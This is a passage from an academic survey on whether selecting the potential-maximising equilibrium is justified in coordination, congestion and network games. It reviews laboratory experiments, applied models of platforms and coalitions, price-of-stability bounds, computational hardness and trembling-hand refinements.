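The potential in these tests assumes that players care only about their own earnings. Chen and Chen (2011), in *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection*, asked what happens when they also care about their partner's. Suppose each player puts weight α on the average earnings of the others and 1 − α on their own. Everyone receives the same minimum, so this changes only how the costs count, and with a benefit of 1 per unit the potential becomes

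P = min(e₁, …, eₙ) − c(1 − α)(e₁ + … + eₙ).

High effort now maximises the potential if c is below 1/[n(1 − α)]. For two players with c = 3/4, this requires α to be above 1/3.

Chen and Chen ran Goeree and Holt's high-cost game for 50 rounds with 216 people in 18 sessions. In some sessions they divided people into a red and a green group by a random draw of cards. In others, group members also discussed online for up to ten minutes whether Klee or Kandinsky had painted two pictures. People then played only with members of their own group or only with members of the other. The control sessions had no groups.

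The draw of cards alone made no significant difference. The controls chose an average effort of about 139. After the discussion, people who played within their own group averaged 24 units higher, and their efforts moved towards 170 in all three sessions. People who had the same discussion but played with the other group did no better than the controls, so discussion alone was not enough to raise effort.

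Other details fit less well. Eight of the twelve sessions with groups moved towards the highest effort, but only six of the twelve matched people within their own group. At least two of the eight therefore matched people with outsiders, for whom α should be lowest. People in the own-group sessions also had only five possible partners, compared with eleven in the controls, which may have made them care more about each one. The theory predicts that a stronger group identity raises effort, but because α does not appear in the monetary payoffs, an analyst needs to measure it separately to predict which side of 1/3 a group will be on.

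### Do costly mistakes happen less often?

Average efforts give only indirect evidence about the learning process. Two experiments tested the logit rule's assumption about mistakes directly by comparing each choice with the best response to what others had just done.

Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, studied people playing coordination games on networks and found that 96 per cent of choices were best responses. The remaining choices were less frequent when they meant giving up more payoff, as the logit rule requires. They also varied from person to person and with the payoffs people had recently received, in a way that resembled trial and error. The logit rule includes neither influence.

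Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, found instead that how often people deviated from the best response depended on the payoff from the best response, but not on the payoff from the deviation. Under the logit rule, only the difference between the two payoffs should matter. Twenty people played 200 rounds of a game in which everyone wanted to match everyone else, but one group preferred action a and the other preferred b. More than 92 per cent of choices were best responses.

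The effects of the best response's payoff and the loss from a mistake are hard to separate in this game. In one version, a member of the first group earns 0.45 from a and 0.09 from b when 15 of the other 19 people choose a. When only 12 do, a earns 0.36 and b earns 0.16. The best response then earns less and a mistake loses less, so either could explain more frequent mistakes. Researchers can separate the two explanations only by comparing groups, actions or versions of the game. Lim and Neary had 80 payoff levels, and they note that half of Mäs and Nax's treatments had only six. Participants in the earlier experiment also did not know the network or one another's payoffs, so both results may be right for their own settings.

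The disagreement matters because the payoff from a best response includes the part that the potential leaves out. Suppose mistakes became exponentially rarer as the payoff from the best response rose, regardless of the payoff from the mistake. Two hunters would then make fewer mistakes at Stag-Stag, where the best response earns 4, than at Hare-Hare, where it earns 3, so in the long run they would hunt stag. A population of 100 would still end up hunting hare, because leaving all-Hare takes three times as many mistakes as leaving all-Stag.

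Lim and Neary also found that deviations became rarer over time and tended to go in particular directions. Some participants said afterwards that they had deviated on purpose, to show others that they were unhappy with the current outcome. Models of stochastic stability usually assume that accidental deviations continue at a steady rate forever. If people stop deviating after a while, a group may stay at the equilibrium it has reached.

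Mistakes in one game can also depend on the other games people might face. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, found that people coordinated more often when the experimenters drew the payoffs from a narrower range. They argue that people use their limited mental resources to distinguish the payoffs they are likely to meet, and they attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to this cognitive noise. A precision estimated in one experiment may therefore not apply in another, even if the game is the same.

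### Networks in the laboratory

Maximising the potential selects the risk-dominant convention on any network of identical players, but participants in the experiment reported in *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games* did not always coordinate on it. Experienced participants coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium even though it was risk-dominated. Inexperienced groups adjusted gradually, and the shape of the network did not affect how likely they were to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Participants' reactions to deviations from an established equilibrium also cast doubt on the idea that noise pushes groups towards the risk-dominant one.

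In *Coordination on Networks* (2013), Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues compared a network of tight cliques with a random one. Simulations had suggested that cliques would help people reach the efficient outcome, but cliques made no difference in the laboratory. Participants were not following a pure best-response rule, and when the researchers simulated the rule participants actually used, the results agreed with the experiment.

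A minimum-effort game on a network would distinguish more sharply between maximising the potential and efficiency. *Minimum Effort Games on Networks* (Harkins, 2016) analyses the case where each link pays according to the lower effort of the two people it joins. Suppose four people are all linked to one another and an effort of e costs e²/2. Any common effort up to 3 is an equilibrium, and all four are best off at 3. At a common effort e, the potential is 6e − 2e², which is highest at 1.5, so a group that settled near one of these efforts would be far from the other.

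## Objections to maximising the potential as a rule of convenience

Economists who study platforms, contracts or coalitions often want one prediction from a model with several equilibria. Many choose the potential maximiser and cite earlier work in support, without modelling the private signals, rare types or learning that would lead players to it.

### The rule in applied work

A platform that connects buyers and sellers is worth joining only if people on the other side join too. Chan (2021), in *Divide and conquer in two-sided markets*, shows that many models of such platforms are weighted potential games and uses the potential maximiser to determine who joins. Chan's stated reason is that "many theoretical and experimental studies" justify the rule. The rule implies that platforms often subsidise one side and charge the other.

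A service with two possible users shows why. If both join, it is worth 1 to the first user and 3 to the second, and it is worth nothing to someone who joins alone. A platform that trusted the users to coordinate would charge them almost 1 and 3. But at those prices neither joining is also an equilibrium, and it has the higher potential. If the users pay p₁ and p₂, the weighted potential of both joining, compared with neither, is

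1 − p₁ − p₂/3.

The platform earns most, subject to this not being negative, by letting the first user in free and charging the second 3.

Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, applies the same rule to a principal who offers contracts to several agents. Chan justifies the rule on the grounds that it selects the same equilibrium as global games in supermodular weighted potential games, and the same equilibrium as risk dominance in two-by-two games.

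The main result holds under weaker assumptions than the rule, however. In the example, the first user loses nothing by joining for free, whatever the second does. The second user expects the first to join and so will pay up to 3. If prices are slightly lower, both strictly prefer to join, so the platform can earn almost 3 even if it always expects the worst equilibrium. It could not earn more than 3 under potential maximisation, so these contracts are also best under any belief between the two. Chan proves this for all beliefs more pessimistic than potential maximisation, given two conditions concerning which agents' actions reinforce one another. An optimistic platform would still prefer to charge both users.

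Other applications rely on the rule more heavily. Garratt, Qin and colleagues (2004), in *Potential Maximization and Coalition Government Formation*, use it to predict that parties will form a government with more members than it needs for a majority when their policies are close together relative to the value of governing. They justify the rule by experiment. Garratt and Qin's working paper of the same title (2000) reports that in four of the five games, over 98 per cent of the observed equilibrium outcomes maximised the potential. This figure excludes plays that did not end in equilibrium.

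*Network Formation and Potential Games* (Slikker and van den Nouweland, 2001) studies which networks form when players maximise the potential. It introduces the maximisers as a refinement of Nash equilibrium, but calling them a refinement only describes the rule and gives no reason for players to follow it.

### What the potential measures

Monderer and Shapley asked what firms in an oligopoly jointly try to maximise when their game has a potential, and said that they had no answer. Suppose two firms have no costs and sell at a price of 12 minus their total output. With outputs q₁ and q₂, the potential is

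12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂.

It is highest when each firm produces 4.

| Output of each firm | Potential | Joint profit | Joint profit plus consumers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 36 | 54 |
| 4 | 48 | 32 | 64 |
| 6 | 36 | 0 | 72 |

The firms would earn more by producing 3 each, and society as a whole would gain most if they produced 6 each. The potential measures neither the firms' profits nor society's gain, so it is hard to see why anyone would want to maximise it.

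The best reply is that no player has to want to maximise the potential. A player following the logit rule compares only their own payoffs, and a player in a global game responds only to their beliefs about the others. The potential summarises these private incentives.

Chan's contracts also give the potential a monetary meaning, at least when it is exact and the players' actions reinforce one another. Suppose a principal wants to move two hunters from Hare-Hare to Stag-Stag without asking either to trust the other. The first hunter would lose 3 by hunting stag alone, so he needs a payment of 3. The second would then gain 1 by following, so he would pay up to 1 to do so. The net cost is 2, which equals the fall in potential from Hare-Hare to Stag-Stag. In general, the difference in potential is the most a principal can collect, or the least it must pay, when moving everyone to a new profile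 in this way. If the potential is only weighted, the total depends on whom the principal approaches first.

### Strict equalities and arbitrary functions

Even a weighted potential usually requires payoffs to satisfy exact equalities. Applied models often satisfy them because of how economists build the models. In one of Chan's examples, each person's benefit from joining is their own valuation multiplied by a common function of how many others have joined, and the valuations serve as the weights.

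A small addition to the model can remove the potential. Suppose three people may join a network, the third person counts double, and each member's benefit is the square of the other members' total importance. If the second person stays out, the third's joining raises the first's benefit by 4, and the first's joining raises the third's by 1. If the second person is in, the two increases are 8 and 3. A weighted potential requires a fixed ratio between these effects, but the ratio is 4 when the second person is out and 8/3 when the second person is in.

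The prediction can survive when the equalities fail slightly. Suppose a two-action game has a weighted potential that is highest only when everyone chooses 0, and we add a small amount to the potential for each player who chooses 1. If the amount is small enough, all 0 is still the only maximiser, but every switch to 1 raises the new function by more than the player's weighted gain. The new function is therefore still a monotone potential after any sufficiently small change in payoffs. If it is supermodular, all 0 is robust in the changed game too. This argument does not cover large departures from the equalities.

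Congestion games show how a game can fail to have a potential. Players choose resources such as roads, and a resource's cost depends on how many players use it. These games always have an exact potential. But if some players add more to congestion than others, as a lorry does on a road, there may be no pure equilibrium and therefore no potential. *A Unifying Approximate Potential for Weighted Congestion Games* (2020) uses approximate potentials to derive bounds on players' costs, rather than to choose among equilibria.

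More games have ordinal potentials than exact ones, but ordinal potentials make the choice of equilibrium arbitrary. In the stag hunt, one ordinal potential equals 2 at Stag-Stag, 1 at Hare-Hare and 0 elsewhere, so maximising it selects Stag-Stag. Swapping the 2 and the 1 gives another ordinal potential for the same game, which selects Hare-Hare.

This function gives the wrong best response when a hunter thinks the other will choose Stag with a probability between 1/3 and 3/4. Hunters who received the function as their payoff would choose Stag at any probability above 1/3, but the real hunters require 3/4. This matters because the arguments from private signals and rare types depend on what players do when they are unsure.

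The function does give the right best response when the other hunter is certain to choose a particular action. Game theorists call such a function a best-response potential, and some network models have only this kind. Chan warns that the justification for maximising the potential does not carry over to those models.

The same objection does not apply to weighted potentials. Chan proved that when a game allows more than one set of weights, the choice among them never changes the maximisers. For example, if four hunters form two separate pairs, an analyst can multiply one pair's part of the potential by 5 without affecting the other pair.

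The proof compares two weighted potentials, the first of which is highest at profile a*. Starting from any other profile, the players switch to their actions in a* one at a time. Each switch changes the second potential by a positive multiple of the change in the first, and the multiple depends only on who switches. The players switch in order of their multiples, smallest first. From any point in the sequence, the remaining changes in the first potential add up to zero or more, because the sequence ends at that potential's maximum. Since later changes have multiples at least as large as earlier ones, the total change in the second potential is also zero or more, so a* maximises the second potential too.

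### How bad the selected outcome can be

The equilibrium that maximises the potential can give players arbitrarily less than another equilibrium would. Suppose each hunter got an extra 100 whenever the other hunted stag. Each would then get 104 at Stag-Stag and still only 3 at Hare-Hare, but the potential would not change, so the rule would still select Hare-Hare.

Computer scientists have found limits for congestion games with particular kinds of cost. Since players in these games want low costs, the usual potential measures cost, and its minimiser takes the place of the maximiser. Disser, Feldmann and colleagues (2012), in *Improving the H_k-Bound on the Price of Stability*, study k players who each need a path through a network and split the cost of every link equally with its other users. If j players use a link of cost c, it adds

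c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j)

to the potential. Write H_k for the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. The potential is therefore at least the total cost and at most H_k times the total cost. Let N be a potential minimiser and O the cheapest outcome. Then

cost(N) ≤ potential(N) ≤ potential(O) ≤ H_k × cost(O).

For 100 players, H_k is about 5.2.

If links work in only one direction, some games come arbitrarily close to this bound. Suppose three players can share a link costing 1.1 or use private links costing 1, 1/2 and 1/3. If all three share, each pays 0.37, so the player whose private link costs 1/3 leaves. The other two would then pay 0.55 each, so the player whose private link costs 1/2 leaves. The last player would have to pay 1.1 alone, so leaves too. The three then pay 1.83 in total instead of 1.1. But this is the only equilibrium, so no rule for choosing among equilibria could give a lower total.

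Road traffic is another such case. Suppose one road always takes an hour and another takes x hours when a share x of drivers use it. Everyone takes the second road and spends an hour on it, though an even split would reduce the average to 45 minutes. The ratio of these times is 4/3, which matches the limit for potential-minimising traffic in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games* (2008).

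A three-player game from Disser and colleagues is more damaging to the rule. Its potential minimiser costs 1.634 times as much as the cheapest outcome. The cheapest outcome is also an equilibrium, so the loss comes entirely from how the equilibrium is selected.

The rule can also exclude very bad equilibria. Suppose n players each choose between a link costing 1 and a link costing just under n, and the users of each link split its cost equally. If all use the expensive link, each pays just under 1, so nobody gains by switching alone to the cheap link and paying 1. Maximising the potential selects the equilibrium in which all use the cheap link.

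*Tighter Bounds on the Inefficiency Ratio of Stable Equilibria* (Mamageishvili and Penna, 2015) studies a game in which each player assigns a job to one of several identical machines and wants a machine with a low load. The potential is the sum of the squared loads, and efficiency is measured by the highest load on any machine. In one example, eight jobs of sizes 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 7 go to four machines. The loads can be 7, 9, 9 and 9 or 10, 8, 8 and 8. Both give the minimum potential of 292, so the potential does not distinguish a highest load of 9 from one of 10.

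The next table combines their bounds with those in Penna's (2015) *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics*. Each entry compares the highest load with the lowest it could be, for the worst-case set of jobs.

| Outcome | Ratio to the optimum |
|---|---|
| Best equilibrium | 1 |
| Worst potential minimiser | Between 7/6 and 4/3 |
| Worst equilibrium | 2 − 2/(m + 1) |
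| Best stochastically stable state if any group may revise together | 2 − 2/(m + 1) |
| Worst stochastically stable state if any group may revise together | m |

The last two rows show how much the good bound depends on players revising one at a time. Suppose five equal jobs share three machines. Some machine always has at least two jobs, and another has at most one. If everyone on the fuller machine moves to the least loaded one at the same time, each makes a best response to the loads they saw. The machine they left is now empty, so all five can move there, and from there to any arrangement. None of these moves requires a mistake, so every arrangement is stochastically stable, including the one with all five jobs on one machine.

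Even when people revise one at a time, the usual logit theorem covers this model only if all jobs are the same size. If job sizes differ, the sum of squares is a weighted potential, and the logit rule need not select its minimiser. The theorem would apply if each person's cost were their machine's load multiplied by the size of their job, so that people with larger jobs cared more about delay.

### How players could find the maximiser

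The maximum-cut problem is to split a graph's nodes into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. It becomes a game if each node is a player who chooses a group and receives the total weight of their links to the other group. The weight of the cut is then an exact potential. These players want to differ from their neighbours, and in that case finding the maximiser is NP-hard.

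In some potential games, finding the maximiser means solving the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. This is a difficulty for any account of how players reach the maximiser. A computer can simulate players who follow a simple learning rule, so if such players always reached the maximiser in a reasonable time, the simulation would solve the maximum-cut problem efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for NP-hard problems. Logit learning does favour the maximiser in the long run, but if that belief is correct, players in some of these games must take an enormous amount of time to reach it.

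In *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games*, Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues (2024) distinguish the easy cases from the hard ones. The table covers games in which the cost of a resource never falls as more players use it.

| Most resources a player can use | Players all have the same options | Options may differ |
|---|---|---|
| One | Efficient method exists | Efficient method exists |
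| Two | Efficient method exists | NP-hard |
| Three or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

When each player chooses one resource and all players have the same options, all pure equilibria have the same potential, so maximising the potential cannot select among them. Players who take turns lowering their own costs soon reach one of these equilibria.

Approximation does not solve the problem for someone who wants a prediction. When costs rise linearly with use, Bilò and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a profile whose potential is at most 1.5 times the minimum, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better ratio unless P = NP. But a profile with nearly the lowest potential may be very different from the minimiser, and it may not be an equilibrium.

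One reply is that ordinary equilibria can be hard to find too. According to *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2011), finding any local minimum of the potential is PLS-complete in general congestion games, so it is as hard as any local search problem. An economist who accepts Nash equilibrium as a prediction in these games already assumes that players solve a hard problem. Still, players who stop at a poor local optimum are at an equilibrium and have no indication that a better one exists.

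A stronger reply is that the maximiser is hard to compute mostly in games where the argument for selecting it is weaker. In two-action supermodular games, where the results on private signals and rare types are strongest, an efficient algorithm can find it.

The problem can be hard even when players want to coordinate. Bilò and colleagues show that minimising the potential is NP-hard when a resource's cost to each user falls as more players use it, even if each player chooses between only two resources and all resources have the same cost function. Suppose player 1 chooses between resources r and s, player 2 between s and t, and player 3 between t and r. Each prefers to share a resource. Supermodularity requires two players who can share a resource to rank it the same way, as either their higher or their lower action. If s is the higher action for players 1 and 2, then r and t are their lower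 actions, so both of player 3's options would have to be the lower one. The same conflict arises if s is the lower action, so no ordering of the actions makes this game supermodular.

Players may take a long time to reach the potential maximiser even when it is easy to calculate. For example, 100 hunters who all play against one another may stay at all-Stag for longer than anyone could observe.

### Stability against trembles

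Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean (2014), in *Refinements of Nash equilibrium in potential games*, defend the maximisers on different grounds. Suppose each player trembles, meaning that with a small probability they play an unintended action drawn from a distribution that gives every action some chance. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if, for at least one pattern of trembles, it is the limit of equilibria of such games as the trembles shrink. Strategic stability is stricter, requiring that every pattern of small trembles leave an equilibrium near the set and that no smaller closed set have this property.

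Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean proved that if the potential is upper semicontinuous, meaning that it never drops suddenly at a limit point, then its maximisers include a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium and contain a strategically stable set. Every finite potential game meets this condition. They averaged the potential over the trembles, which gives a potential for the game with trembles, so the maximisers of the average are equilibria of that game. As the trembles shrink, the average approaches the original potential, and its maximisers approach maximisers of the original.

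The theorem does not support every maximiser. Suppose two players each get 0 if both choose B and 1 otherwise. Three profiles maximise the potential, but only (A,A) is trembling-hand perfect, since a player who chooses B gets 0 if the other trembles to B. Almost every finite potential game, however, has a single maximiser, and that maximiser is robust to every pattern of small trembles.

In games with infinitely many actions, the result can fail if the potential drops suddenly. In one example, player 1 chooses 1 or a fraction from the list 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, while player 2 chooses any number from 0 to 1. Both get player 1's number if player 2 chooses 0. Otherwise both get 1/2 if player 1 chose a fraction, and nothing if player 1 chose 1. The only equilibrium is (1, 0), which also maximises the potential. If player 2 might tremble and choose a number other than 0, player 1 does better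 with a fraction close enough to 1 than with 1 itself. But the next fraction on the list is always better, so the game with trembles has no equilibrium.

These results answer the objection that the maximiser might be a fragile equilibrium, but they do not explain why players would prefer it to another equilibrium that is just as stable. For example, Stag-Stag and Hare-Hare are both strict, so both survive every pattern of small trembles.

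Garratt and Qin (2003), in *On potential maximization as a refinement of Nash equilibrium*, come closer to what the critics ask for. They specify an adjustment process that converges to the potential maximisers in cooperation-formation games, where players choose whom to cooperate with. It works for any such game with three players, and for larger games if they are superadditive, meaning that two separate groups can achieve at least as much together as apart. Economists who study other families of games still need to find a mechanism for them.

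### Which applications have a mechanism behind them

The case for selecting the potential maximiser in Chan's models of platforms and contracts is strongest when each person's participation makes joining more attractive to the others. The models are then supermodular games with a weighted potential, so the maximiser is robust to rare types and is the outcome selected when players have accurate private signals. Chan notes that Sakovics and Steiner (2012) derived contracts of the same form from an explicit global game. The logit rule gives less support, because users with different valuations have different weights in the potential.

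The conditions about information still need to be checked in each market. A platform's prices are public, and the number of its users often is too. If public news about the platform's value is very precise, players may coordinate on it, and private signals no longer select the maximiser. If sellers on the platform also compete with one another, the game may not be supermodular. The theorem about rare types with a dominant action still applies to a unique maximiser, but it does not show whether players will choose that equilibrium. Chan's contracts avoid much of this difficulty because they remain optimal for a principal who expects an outcome worse than the maximiser.

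In network formation, logit learning offers a mechanism for reaching a potential maximiser if the potential is exact and players revise one at a time. Suppose a link forms only when both players agree to it. If neither has agreed, one can do so without loss, and the other then gains by accepting if the link is worthwhile. The theorems about unique maximisers are harder to apply, because a link is missing whether one player refuses it or both do. Unless the network with the highest potential contains every link, several action profiles produce it and tie for the maximum.

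The coalition model has the weakest theoretical support of these applications. Several parties can negotiate and change their plans together, whereas a potential measures only what one player gains by moving alone. The experiments are good evidence for the games that Garratt and colleagues tested, but extending the prediction to real parliaments would require a reason to think that party leaders bargain the way the participants played.

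Congestion games with equal cost shares have an exact potential, so logit learning favours the potential's minimiser if players revise one at a time. That assumption is reasonable for software that an engineer controls, but not for drivers who all choose a route at the same hour. In a large network, both drivers and software may fail to reach the minimiser within any useful time.
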